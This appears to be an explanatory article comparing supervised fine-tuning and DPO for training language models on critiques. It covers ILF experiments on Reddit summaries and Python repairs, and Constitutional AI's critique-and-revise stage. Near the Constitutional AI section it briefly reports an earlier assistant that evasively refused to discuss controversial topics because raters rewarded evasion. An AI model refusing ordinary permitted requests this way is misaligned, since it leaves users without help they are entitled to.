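# Training on Critiques: Corrected Demonstrations Compared with Preference Objectives

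## Two ways to train a model on a critique

Training on critiques is a family of methods that use comments on a language model's answers to improve the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and it answers a prompt by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) according to those probabilities. After the model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers adjust these probabilities, often with coarse signals such as a person's choice between two answers. A critique carries more information than a choice because it describes what is wrong with an answer or what could be better in it.

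Standard training methods cannot use a critique directly. They make many small changes to the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number computed from the model's probabilities. Most methods therefore use the critique to produce a revision, a new version of the answer that acts on the critique. A developer can then train the model to produce the revision as the correct answer, or train it to favour the revision over the original answer. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used the same set of revisions in both ways in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, and they regard it as an open question how to train on revisions in a principled way.

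### One answer through both routes

Suppose someone asks a model when the Suez Canal opened and how long it is. The model answers, "The Suez Canal opened in 1859 and is about 193 kilometres long." A critic objects that digging began in 1859 but the canal opened in 1869. The revised answer is, "The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and is about 193 kilometres long."

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes the question and the revision, and leaves out both the flawed answer and the critique. A revision in this role is a corrected demonstration. The loss is

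SFT loss = −log p(revision | prompt)

where p is the probability that the model in training, also known as the policy, gives to the whole revision. That probability is a product with one factor per token, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. It would reach zero if the model gave the revision every time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the flawed answer. It needs a preference pair, here the revision marked as better and the original marked as worse, together with a frozen copy of the starting model. Each answer has a log-ratio: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. A positive log-ratio means that the answer has become more likely since training began. The loss is

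DPO loss = −log σ( β × [log-ratio of revision − log-ratio of original] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The difference in the square brackets is the margin. The loss falls as the margin grows, and it depends on nothing else.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this formula from the older goal of maximizing reward minus β times the model's distance from its starting point. The best policy for that goal multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The derivation assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between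 their rewards. The shared term cancels, and only the two log-ratios remain.

Revisions only partly fit this account. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that a ranking by human judges is evidence that one answer has the higher reward, whereas revising an answer only tends to raise its reward, by an unknown amount. An intermediate edit that leaves the answer inconsistent might even lower the reward.

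The table shows how differently the two losses behave for three possible results of training. It assumes that β is 0.1 and that the revision starts with probability 0.010 and the original with 0.200.

| | Revision | Original | All other answers | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.790 | 4.605 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.030 | 0.195 | 0.775 | 3.507 | 0.639 |
| Outcome B | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.972 | 4.828 | 0.595 |
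| Outcome C | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.720 | 2.526 | 0.595 |

At the start both log-ratios are zero, so the DPO loss is log 2, or 0.693. In outcome A the revision's log-ratio is log(0.030/0.010) = 1.099 and the original's is log(0.195/0.200) = −0.025. Multiplying the margin of 1.124 by β gives 0.112, and the loss is 0.639. In outcome B both log-ratios are negative, at −0.223 for the revision and −2.303 for the original, but the margin is larger, at 2.079, and the loss is lower, at 0.595.

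The DPO loss is therefore lower for outcome B than for outcome A, although in B the revision has lost a fifth of its probability. The SFT loss is lower for A, and for B it is higher than it was before training. In outcome C, the revision is eight times as likely as before and the original is as likely as before, yet the DPO loss is the same as in B. This is because the loss depends only on how much the ratio of the revision's probability to the original's has changed, and in both outcomes that ratio has grown by a factor of eight.

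We can't yet conclude that SFT ranks the two outcomes correctly. The model still produces the sentence with the wrong date in 195 of 1,000 answers in outcome A, but in only 20 in outcome B. Whether B is a good result depends on what the model writes instead.

### Where the lost probability goes

The two answers together held 0.210 of the probability at the start and hold 0.028 in outcome B. The other 0.182 has moved to other answers. If it went to "It opened in 1869 and runs for 193 kilometres", B would be by far the best result for a user. But it could equally have gone to a sentence with the year 1856, or to a string of repeated phrases. The DPO loss is 0.595 in all of these cases.

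Training on a preference loss can lower the probability of the better answer even as the loss improves, and several groups have measured this in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It classes the displacement as benign if the answers that become more probable are as good as the better answer, and as catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance opposite in meaning.

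Each DPO update pushes the revision up and the original down with equal weight, but the revision's probability can still fall because the two sentences share almost all their words. If the model becomes less likely to begin with "The Suez Canal opened in", the probabilities of both answers fall by the same factor. That factor cancels out of the margin, so the loss does not penalize the drop. According to the theory that Razin and colleagues develop, the more alike the model's internal representations of the two answers are, as they are likely to be when a revision changes only one digit, the more the better answer's probability tends to fall.

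Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where probability goes when training makes one option less likely. A language model turns scores for all possible next tokens into probabilities that sum to one. Pushing one option down moves most of its probability to whichever other option was already the most likely, and if the model was confident to begin with, nearly everything else goes down too. They call this the squeezing effect, and they prove it for a simple classifier before extending the argument to language models. The effect is strongest when the option being pushed down was already unlikely.

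This suggests that the problem grows as training succeeds. At a probability of 0.200, the wrong answer is common and well worth pushing down. At 0.020, a further push gains little and disturbs more of the distribution. The DPO loss reduces the weight on each update as the margin grows, but with β at 0.1 the reduction is small. Apart from the constant β, the weight is 0.50 at the start and still 0.45 in outcome B. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) proposes a stronger reduction, which weakens the push on a worse answer once the model already assigns it a very low probability.

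More comparisons would reduce the ambiguity. If a dataset fixed the difference in reward between every two answers to a prompt, the policy's probabilities for those answers would be fully determined, because they must sum to one. A single pair fixes only one of an enormous number of differences.

SFT has the opposite problem, because nothing in the corrected demonstration marks "1859" as a mistake. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) observes that the SFT loss contains no direct penalty for tokens outside the target answer. Raising the probability of "1869" lowers that of "1859" at that point in the sentence, but only because the probabilities must sum to one, and it lowers correct alternatives such as "November 1869" in the same way. Training also raises the probability of the opening words that the right and wrong sentences share, so the wrong sentence can become more likely than it was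 before training.

A preference pair marks the mistake by contrasting it with the revision, but it doesn't show that the revision is good. Suppose the reviser had mistakenly written 1867. Using that revision as a demonstration would be harmful, since SFT would train the model to state another wrong year. It would be acceptable as the preferred half of a pair, because the pair only indicates that the revision is better than the original, and 1867 is closer to the truth than 1859. Preference training can therefore tolerate a mediocre reviser, but for the same reason it cannot by itself show the model when an answer is good enough.

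Developers often combine the two, commonly by running SFT before DPO. Hong and colleagues instead add a term for the preference pair to the SFT loss. Neither the SFT loss nor the DPO loss contains the words of the critique. The critic's explanation that digging began in 1859 affects the model only through the digit it changed.

### Text that the model would write itself

Training text is on-policy if the current model wrote it under the prompt the model will see in use, and off-policy otherwise. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a novice will seldom reach. A model trained this way can suffer from compounding error, in which it makes an early mistake that never appears in its demonstrations and then drifts further and further from anything it has practised. On-policy reinforcement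 learning, in which the model tries an answer and receives a score, is like playing chess without a coach. The player learns from positions in their own games, but losing a game doesn't show them which move was responsible.

A critique can identify the specific move in an answer that affected its score, which the score alone doesn't show. A stronger model can do the same by grading every token of a weaker model's own answer. This method is called on-policy distillation, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted it.

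In the Suez example the original answer is on-policy, at least when training begins, because the model wrote it in reply to the bare question. The revision is off-policy, and this holds even if the same model wrote it. While revising, the model had the critique in front of it, and with the right year in view it might produce the revision nearly every time. In use it will have only the question, and there the revision's probability is 0.010. The gap between the training targets and what the model tends to write is the distribution mismatch. The original answer also goes stale, since a model that has reached outcome B would hardly ever write it. (Importance weighting, which adjusts for the difference between the model that wrote a text and the model now in training, can repair some mismatches of this kind.)

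The usual measure of distance between two probability distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all answers of P(answer) × log [ P(answer) / Q(answer) ]

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the trained model as P, the starting model as Q, and all other answers lumped together, it is 0.013 in outcome A, 0.154 in B and 0.100 in C. These are minimum values, since any change in the relative probabilities of the other answers would add to them. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses the same quantity, computed on the newly trained task, to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model. The objective from which DPO is derived also penalizes this divergence, with weight β. But the DPO loss contains log-ratios for only two answers, so B and C have the same loss even though the divergence is about 50% larger in B.

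The KL divergence between two distributions, P and Q, changes when they are swapped. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, note that SFT amounts to minimising the forward version, with the demonstrations as P and the model as Q. This version averages over the demonstrations and heavily penalises the model for giving any of them a very low probability, so the model learns to cover them all. The reverse version averages over the model's own answers and penalises those that are unlikely under the target distribution, so a model can satisfy it fairly well by producing only one good kind of answer. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) assigns reinforcement learning to this reverse side. Xiao and colleagues remark that both directions would lead to the same policy with complete data and unlimited computation, but the difference matters in practice because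 real datasets are small.

### Four questions to put to any correction

Two methods that train on critiques can use the same loss and have little else in common. The answers to four further questions cover most of the other differences.

A person, a stronger model or the model being trained can write the correction. A person who edits an answer directly can add knowledge that the model lacks, but CH-Wang and colleagues observe that such editing is mentally taxing and hard to scale. In their method, people only highlight passages and give reasons, and the model that wrote the answer rewrites it. The rewrite is then limited by what the model knows, unless the critique supplies the missing fact. The model can put 1869 into its answer because the critic named the year. If the critic had written only "wrong date", the model would have had to guess.

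Fidelity is the degree to which a revision makes the changes requested in the critique and no others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses an unusually strict prompt for revisers, with instructions such as "Do not fix other errors. Do not improve style." CH-Wang and colleagues use a looser prompt, which tells the model to address one disliked passage at a time and keep roughly to the original length, but allows changes to the surrounding text where they are needed for coherence. Some critiques hardly constrain the reviser. For example, CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators tick "I just disagree with it" as a reason.

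The model also trains on anything else the reviser changes. If the corrected Suez answer also gains a friendly greeting, SFT trains the greeting along with the date, and DPO can widen the margin between the two answers through the greeting alone. Minimal edits reduce this problem, but they produce near-identical pairs, which are the most prone to displacement according to the theory of Razin and colleagues. The revision that shows a human reader the correction most clearly may therefore cause problems for DPO.

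For a single revision, the SFT loss before training measures how far the correction lies from what the model would say itself. The loss is 4.6 in the example, and SFT pulls the model harder toward targets that are further away. For preference pairs, opinion has shifted on where the answers should come from. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a view current around the release of the open model Tülu 3 in 2024, that the model in training should write some of them. A later view, known as Delta Learning, holds that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 accordingly took their better answers from a large Qwen model and their worse ones from a very small one.

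A model trained on the Suez correction might learn only one date, or it might learn to distinguish a canal's opening from the start of digging. It might also start naming later years when it shouldn't. Neither loss measures which of these happens, because both include only the training prompt. Ren and Sutherland break down the effect of one small update on another prompt into three factors: the model's current predictions for that prompt, how similarly the network treats the two texts, and the push that the loss exerts on the training answer. Switching from SFT to DPO changes the push and adds a second text, the original answer, through which the update can affect other prompts. How much the update affects a question about the Panama Canal depends on the similarity inside the network, and the only way to find out is to ask the trained model that question.

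## Human feedback rewritten by a model: summaries and code

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) is an early method for training language models on written critiques. A person criticises a model's answer, a language model rewrites the answer to address the critique, and supervised fine-tuning trains a model on the rewritten answer. Researchers based mainly at New York University developed ILF between 2022 and 2024. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tried the idea on 100 Reddit posts, using critiques that the researchers wrote themselves. The name dates from 2023, when *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) repeated the work with hired annotators and 5,000 posts. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues,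 2023) applied the method to short Python programs. A journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), later combined the work on Reddit posts and code.

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and later work uses ILF as a baseline. The experiments remain useful because they measured how often revisions followed the critique and compared demonstrations written by people with those written by a model.

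### From critique to training target

Suppose a Reddit user asks whether to lend a brother money for the third time. A model's summary mentions the new loan but leaves out that the brother never repaid the first two. An annotator writes a critique pointing out the omission. The reviser, a language model, receives the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five revisions.

A judge model then scores each revision using a yes-or-no question about whether it incorporates the critique. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", averaged over five wordings of the question. The highest-scoring revision becomes the corrected demonstration, which trains the summarising model to mention the unpaid loans without a prompt to do so. The cycle can then repeat, with annotators criticising new summaries from the trained model.

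In the 2023 study, OpenAI's text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote the original summaries, wrote the revisions and judged them. OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune that model, so Scheurer and colleagues trained the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead. ILF is designed to start from an answer by the model being trained, but the original answers in this experiment came from a closely related model, so they were off-policy from the start.

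### The objective and its shortcut

The derivation of ILF begins with an ideal distribution over answers, in which better answers are more probable:

target(y) ∝ exp( β × R(y) )

Here y is an answer to a given prompt, R(y) is its quality, and ∝ means "proportional to". A larger β concentrates the target on the best answers. (In the DPO derivation β works the other way round, because the reward is divided by it.) The aim is to minimise KL(target ‖ p), where p is the policy. This is the forward direction of the divergence, which Xiao and colleagues identify with SFT. The target does not depend on the model's parameters, so the same p also minimises

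loss = − sum over all y of target(y) × log p(y | prompt)

Nobody can compute this sum. It has a term for every possible answer, and the constant that makes the target sum to one is unknown. Drawing samples from the target is no easier. The standard way around the problem is importance sampling, which draws answers from some more convenient distribution q and corrects for the difference with weights:

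loss ≈ − sum over samples of w_i × log p(y_i | prompt), with w_i = target(y_i) / q(y_i)

The method works best when q is already close to the target. In ILF, q is the whole pipeline: a model writes an answer, a person criticises it, and the reviser responds to the critique. A good critique brings q closer to the target by steering the samples towards answers that are more probable under the target.

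Sampling from q is easy, but calculating q(y) for a particular revision would require the probability of every critique that a person might have written. ILF therefore takes a shortcut and treats all sampled revisions as equally likely under q. Scheurer and colleagues defend this by saying that the critiques are good enough to make the samples about equally good. The unknown q then cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one, and only the scores remain:

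w_i = exp( β × R_i ) / sum over j of exp( β × R_j )

The experiments use the loss obtained by letting β grow without limit. Take five revisions with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. With β at 1, the best revision has a weight of 0.26 and the worst 0.14. With β at 50, the best has a weight of 0.99. In the limit, its weight is exactly one, and the loss becomes −log p(best revision | prompt), the ordinary SFT loss.

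The assumption that the revisions are equally likely is false, since a language model can be thousands of times as likely to write one sentence as another. At a moderate β, the loss would therefore give too much weight to the phrasings the reviser produces most often. The false assumption does not affect the choice among the five samples when β is infinite, because any gap in score then outweighs any finite ratio between two values of q.

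The infinite β, however, puts all of the target distribution's probability on the single best answer, whereas Scheurer and colleagues set out to train a model that gives a diverse set of good ones. Any remaining diversity comes from the randomness of the originals, critiques and revisions, and the formula does not preserve it.

A different substitution probably matters more in practice. R is initially defined as the quality of an answer, but the judge model estimates whether a revision incorporates the critique. Chen and colleagues justify this substitution by assuming conditional independence. As a result, a revision that faithfully carries out a petty or mistaken critique gets a high score.

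### Summaries of Reddit posts

For each of the 5,000 training posts, text-davinci-001 wrote three summaries. An annotator chose the better of two, criticised the third, and then wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The critique had to address the most important shortcoming. In 77% of cases that was coverage, meaning the summary left out something important. Because the same person did all three tasks, the study could compare preferences, critiques and demonstrations on the same posts.

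Annotators took almost as long to write a critique as to write an ideal summary, which weakens the common argument that critiques are much cheaper to collect than demonstrations. On average, a critique took 183 seconds, an ideal summary 196 and a comparison 62. Critiques should save more time on tasks where a good answer takes hours to write, but this study of short texts cannot confirm that.

Human evaluators then ranked summaries of 698 test posts. The win rate in the table is the percentage of posts for which they preferred a method's summary to the human-written one, with ties counted as half a win. Scheurer and colleagues ran two evaluations with different sets of competing summaries, so win rates are comparable only within a column.

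| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, no further training | 22.5 | |
| SFT on the original summaries | 27.3 | |
| SFT on human summaries | 28.9 | 35.4 |
| SFT on chosen revisions (ILF) | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| SFT on critiques followed by revisions | | 26.1 |
| Best of 64 from text-davinci-001 | | 45.1 |
| Best of 64 from the ILF model | | 50.8 |

ILF outperformed the other fine-tuning methods, but its lead over fine-tuning on human summaries was small. In the first evaluation it led by 2.4 points, and both figures had a standard error of 1.7 points. In the second, it led by only 0.6 points. ILF led with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 training posts, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings on the human summaries, which if anything favored the human summaries. It seems safe to say that the revisions were at least as useful as human demonstrations,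 but the data hardly support a stronger claim.

A good part of ILF's gain also does not come from critiques. Plain GPT-3 reached 27.3% after imitating the original, uncorrected summaries, and the revisions added four points. Some of those four points may come from asking a model to try again. The study could not separate this effect from that of the critiques because it did not train a model on revisions made without one.

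In the row for critiques followed by revisions, the model was trained to write a critique of a given summary and then an improved version. This is a rare case in which the words of the critique enter the loss. The model did about ten points worse than ILF. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that producing both texts was too hard for the model or needed more data or better settings.

Selecting among many summaries worked far better than any fine-tuning. The researchers used the annotators' comparisons to train a reward model, a 13-billion-parameter network that estimates how good a summary is. text-davinci-001 then wrote 64 summaries of each test post, and the researchers kept the one with the highest estimate. This also beat every fine-tuned model in the first evaluation. However, it requires generating 64 summaries per post for as long as the system is in use, whereas ILF requires extra work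 only once, during training. Applying the same selection to the ILF model raised the win rate to 50.8%, about level with the human summaries, so the two kinds of feedback seem to have contributed different things.

None of these studies compares SFT with a preference-margin objective. Both 2023 studies appeared in March, two months before Rafailov and colleagues published DPO, and the 2024 journal version kept the original baselines. The preference data also consisted of pairs of uncorrected summaries, so nobody in these studies trained a model to prefer a revision to its original.

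In their 2022 pilot study, Scheurer and colleagues reported a 51.0% win rate against human summaries after training on only 100 critiques. In 2023, training on the same number of posts gave 19.6%, lower than text-davinci-001 scored without any further training. Much of the difference comes from the human summaries used for comparison. The pilot used summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, while the 2023 study used new ones written by annotators, which evaluators preferred 72% of the time. The researchers also wrote the pilot's critiques and judged its final summaries themselves, and their critiques tended to spell out what a better summary should contain.

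ILF is meant to run for several rounds, which would keep the critiques focused on the model's current mistakes. Small experiments with 100 new critiques per round gave mixed results. A model trained on a second round had a win rate of 53.2% against one that had continued training on first-round revisions, but 49.4% against one trained from scratch on 200 first-round revisions. Three rounds helped when the researchers pooled all the revisions and trained from scratch, with a win rate of 55.6%. They suspect that training round by round made the model forget what it had learned earlier.

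### How often the revision followed the critique

Scheurer and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each revision addressed the most important point in the critique. Separately, evaluators compared the revisions with the original summaries.

| Text | Deals with the main criticised point (%) | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Revision made without the critique | 30.8 | 59.4 |
| Random revision made with the critique | 49.6 | 63.9 |
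| Revision chosen by the judge model | 57.4 | 69.1 |
| Human summary | 74.0 | 83.2 |

The chosen revisions missed the main point 43% of the time, but ILF still trained on them because it takes the best of five revisions, however poor all five are. The critique raised the share of revisions that included the main point from 30.8% to 49.6%, but a large part of the improvement in quality did not depend on it. Revisions made without a critique won 59.4% of comparisons, which is 9.4 points above an even split and about half the chosen revisions' lead.

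The human summaries score highest even though their writers were given no critique to act on. This is not very surprising, because the annotator who wrote the ideal summary had just written the critique of the same post and was unlikely to repeat the omission.

These figures cover only half of fidelity, because they don't measure what else a revision changed. The prompt encouraged other changes by calling for a summary that incorporated the feedback and was also better than the given one.

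The judge model helped only modestly. Evaluators preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest revision. Most critiques were about missing information, and a longer summary has room for more of it, so length may be a fair guide to quality here. ILF's gains may also have come partly from longer summaries. The human summaries averaged 41 tokens, much longer than the originals, which averaged 29. In the pilot, the researchers had chosen the revision whose numerical representation was most similar to that of the critique. This worked well with their own explicit critiques, but it did no better than chance with the more varied critiques of hired annotators.

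A simpler test measured both parts of fidelity, which are making the requested change and leaving the rest of the text alone. The researchers generated sentences such as "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot" and told a model to remove one to three particular insults and nothing else. Only an exact match counted as correct. The smallest GPT-3 model succeeded 1.2% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the 175-billion-parameter model 38.5%. The researchers therefore used only the largest models to revise summaries. This size threshold applies to models of that time, prompted without further training. In the code study, a 6.1-billion-parameter model became a usable reviser after fine-tuning on a few dozen examples.

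### Better summaries, worse targets

Evaluators clearly preferred the human summaries to the revisions, but the model trained on the human summaries was slightly worse than the one trained on the revisions, or at best equal to it. The next table compares the three kinds of training target. The loss is GPT-3's average per-token loss on the targets before fine-tuning. The KL divergence is from the fine-tuned model to the original GPT-3.

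| Training target | Preferred to the original summary (%) | Loss before training | KL divergence after training | Win rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 50 (by definition) | 1.19 | 0.83 | 27.3 |
| Chosen revisions | 69.1 | 1.37 | 1.10 | 31.3 |
| Human summaries | 83.2 | 1.61 | 0.55 | 28.9 |

One explanation is that the revisions were easier to learn than the human summaries. They were closer to what GPT-3 would write, and after training, the ILF model predicted unseen revisions better than the model trained on human summaries predicted unseen human summaries. A model that imitates good summaries accurately may outperform one that imitates excellent summaries badly. Closeness alone cannot explain the result, because the original summaries were closest of all and made the worst targets. The revisions seem to have been a good compromise between quality and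 closeness to GPT-3's own writing.

The KL figures complicate this account. If the revisions were closer to GPT-3's own writing, training on them should have changed the model less than training on human summaries. It changed the model twice as much. Scheurer and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the larger change may partly explain the larger gain. (Their text ranks human summaries second for KL divergence, but their figures put them last.)

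The consistency of the model's revisions may be the reason. The loss on a single target shows how strongly that target changes the model, but the total change depends on whether the updates from thousands of targets push in the same direction. One model wrote all the revisions, so its habits recur throughout the dataset. The human summaries came from 31 annotators with different styles, so their updates may have partly cancelled out. Nobody tested this explanation. The divergence measurement also needs caution, because the researchers had the models write 64-token texts from scratch, with no Reddit post to summarise. It shows how far the models had drifted in general, but is weak evidence of how much their summaries had changed.

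The comparison also mixes two differences. A model wrote the revisions by editing existing answers, while people wrote the other summaries from scratch. If the human summaries were worse training targets, either difference could be responsible.

### Repairing programs

The code study separates the two because people repaired the model's own programs. Chen and colleagues used Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 beginners' exercises with three automatic tests each. CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, attempted each exercise 30 times and never solved 321 of them. For each of these, annotators chose a faulty program that looked easy to fix, explained in words what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired it with as few edits as possible. This took 27 minutes on average and cost $23 per program.

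One exercise is to sum the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added up the first three entries. The critique was that the program must ignore zero and negative numbers, and the repair added one line to filter them out.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of CodeGen on 44 human repairs to serve as the reviser. Given human critiques for 128 other exercises, it produced at least one working repair for 61% of them. Automatic tests replaced the judge model, so only correct programs became training targets. The researchers then trained a second copy of CodeGen on 78 of these programs, one per exercise. The table gives the results on 100 test exercises. Pass@1 is the estimated chance that one attempt passes all the tests, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does. The rows for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the journal version by Chen and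 colleagues.

| Training targets | Critic | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26 | 59 |
| MBPP's reference programs | | 22 | 63 |
| Human repairs | Person | 33 | 68 |
| Repairs by fine-tuned CodeGen (ILF) | Person | 36 | 68 |
| Repairs by GPT-3.5 | Person | 34 | 68 |
| Repairs by GPT-4 | Person | 32 | 65 |
| Repairs by InstructGPT, two examples in prompt | InstructGPT | 25 | 59 |

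ILF raised pass@1 by ten points with 78 training examples. Training on its model-written repairs also beat training on human-written ones, but only by three points on 100 exercises, and the two tied on pass@10. The model that wrote the repairs had also been trained on human repairs, so the comparison is weak evidence that models write better training targets than people do.

The gap between human repairs and MBPP's reference programs is much larger. People wrote both for the same exercises, and both pass the tests, yet training on the repairs raised pass@1 by seven points, while training on the reference programs lowered it by four. Chen and colleagues found that more of the reference programs were very improbable under the untrained model, and they argue that such programs are harder to learn from. Human repairs keep most of what the model wrote, and the researchers discarded any that changed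 half of the program or more. The repairs also change the exact place where the model went wrong, whereas a reference program may solve the exercise in an unrelated way. We can't tell from the study how much each of these advantages contributed, but together they seem to matter more than whether a person or a model made the edit.

The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 support the same conclusion. GPT-4 was a far stronger programmer than CodeGen, but its repairs were no better as training targets. Its greater skill made little difference because the tests had already removed every incorrect repair. The differences among the revisers are too small to rank them with confidence.

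A reviser could pass the tests by ignoring the critique and solving the exercise afresh. To test whether the CodeGen model used the critiques, Chen and colleagues gave it critiques of other programs before any fine-tuning. Its pass@10 as a reviser fell from 13.8% to 4.0%, so it was using the right critiques. Fine-tuning raised its pass@10 as a reviser to 47%. Repairs succeeded less often when a critique listed more bugs, and the researchers suggest giving the reviser such critiques one step at a time.

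Both lines of work tested their models on new examples of the kind of task they had trained on, Reddit posts in one case and MBPP exercises in the other. Chen and colleagues think ILF on one dataset might improve a model's performance on a similar one, but they left the question open.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the human critic with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, which wrote both the critiques and the repairs. Training CodeGen on the correct repairs did not improve it. In a sample of 50, InstructGPT's critiques addressed 1.1 bugs on average, against 1.8 for the human ones. Some were off topic, and 14% indicated that a program needed no correction when it had failed its tests. One read only "Great job!" InstructGPT often repaired the program correctly anyway, so the repairs depended little on the critiques. Because the experiment used both a weaker critic and a different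 reviser, it can't show which was responsible for the poor result. However, results were good when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised programs using human critiques, which suggests that InstructGPT's critiques were the problem. Chen and colleagues expected model-written critiques to get better as models improved.

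## Constitutional AI: the model critiques and rewrites its own answers

Constitutional AI uses a model to write both the critiques and the revisions when training a language model to be less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their previous assistant, which had learned about harm from human judgements of its answers, often refused to discuss anything controversial because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. For the new method, people wrote 16 principles for each of two training stages, along with a few worked examples. They still judged answers for helpfulness, but not for harm. Only the first stage, which is supervised, uses critiques.

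### From a harmful prompt to a training target

The supervised stage begins with a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The procedure then randomly selects a principle, which consists of a critique request and a revision request. In this example, the model is first asked to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its last answer, and it responds that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. It is then asked to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and this time it advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

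The revision then replaces the first answer, and the cycle repeats with a newly drawn principle, for four rounds in all. Each revision becomes a corrected demonstration for the original question.

Bai and colleagues used 42,496 prompts written by people and 140,335 generated by a model. Four revisions for each of these 182,831 prompts gave about 731,000 training targets. To preserve helpfulness, they added about 271,000 answers from the helpful assistant, two for each of 135,296 ordinary requests.

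The helpful assistant wrote the revisions, but fine-tuning on them started from a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant, so the model did not quite train on its own revisions.

### What the critique adds

Bai and colleagues scored the answers with a preference model, their name for a reward model trained on comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. In the samples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes. They warn that the scores become less reliable at the high end, so the gains from later rounds are less certain than the gain from the first. Drawing on more principles did not raise the scores, but the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied, which would help in the second stage.

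Bai and colleagues then tested whether the critique was necessary by asking models of different sizes to rewrite answers directly. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models the difference was barely noticeable, though the critiqued revisions always scored slightly higher. One likely reason is that the revision request already specifies the fault, so a capable model told to "remove all harmful content" may not need to spell out what that content is. They kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

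A similar pattern appears in mathematics. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that a separate critique step improved most models' corrections and helped the smallest model the most. That model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 55.6% to 58.0% accuracy on a set of 500 problems.

However, better revisions don't guarantee a better model after training. In *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, Bevan (2024) trained a 12-billion-parameter model in eight languages on each kind of revision, using SFT followed by DPO. A model whose refusals had been removed generated the data. On 600 test prompts, the model trained on critiqued revisions gave harmful answers 25% of the time, compared with 14% for the one trained on direct revisions and 31% for a baseline with no safety data. Bai and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite ranking of the two revision methods at that size. Bevan suspects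 that data quality explains the difference, because stray remarks such as "here's the revised response" were much more common in the critiqued set.

### Why there is a second stage

In the second stage, the supervised model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chooses the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues trained a new preference model on 182,831 of these choices and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the supervised model to write answers that score well on the preference model. Neither answer in a pair is a revision of the other, because this stage has no rewriting step.

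Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. The supervised model was more helpful and less harmful than the pretrained model. It was less helpful than both the helpful-only assistant and an assistant trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less harmful than the first of these assistants but more harmful than the second. After the second stage, the model was significantly less harmful than all of them. It beat the assistant trained on human judgements partly because the crowdworkers now had instructions to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one, whereas that assistant had learned from older judgements that rewarded evasion.

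Bai and colleagues intended the supervised stage mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes produces. If a model declines a harmful request with an explanation once in 1,000 answers and otherwise complies, only about one pair of answers in 500 contains both kinds, and comparing the answers in the other pairs teaches the model little. If supervised training raises the rate to 30%, 42% of pairs contain both. Reinforcement learning can then be shorter and address the model's remaining faults.

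The sequence shows that AI comparisons could improve a model already trained on revisions. It can't show that comparisons are the better signal, because the second stage started from the model the first had produced, used about 965,000 further prompts and drew on human comparisons for helpfulness. It also can't show how much the supervised stage contributed to the final model, since every model trained on AI comparisons had already gone through that stage.

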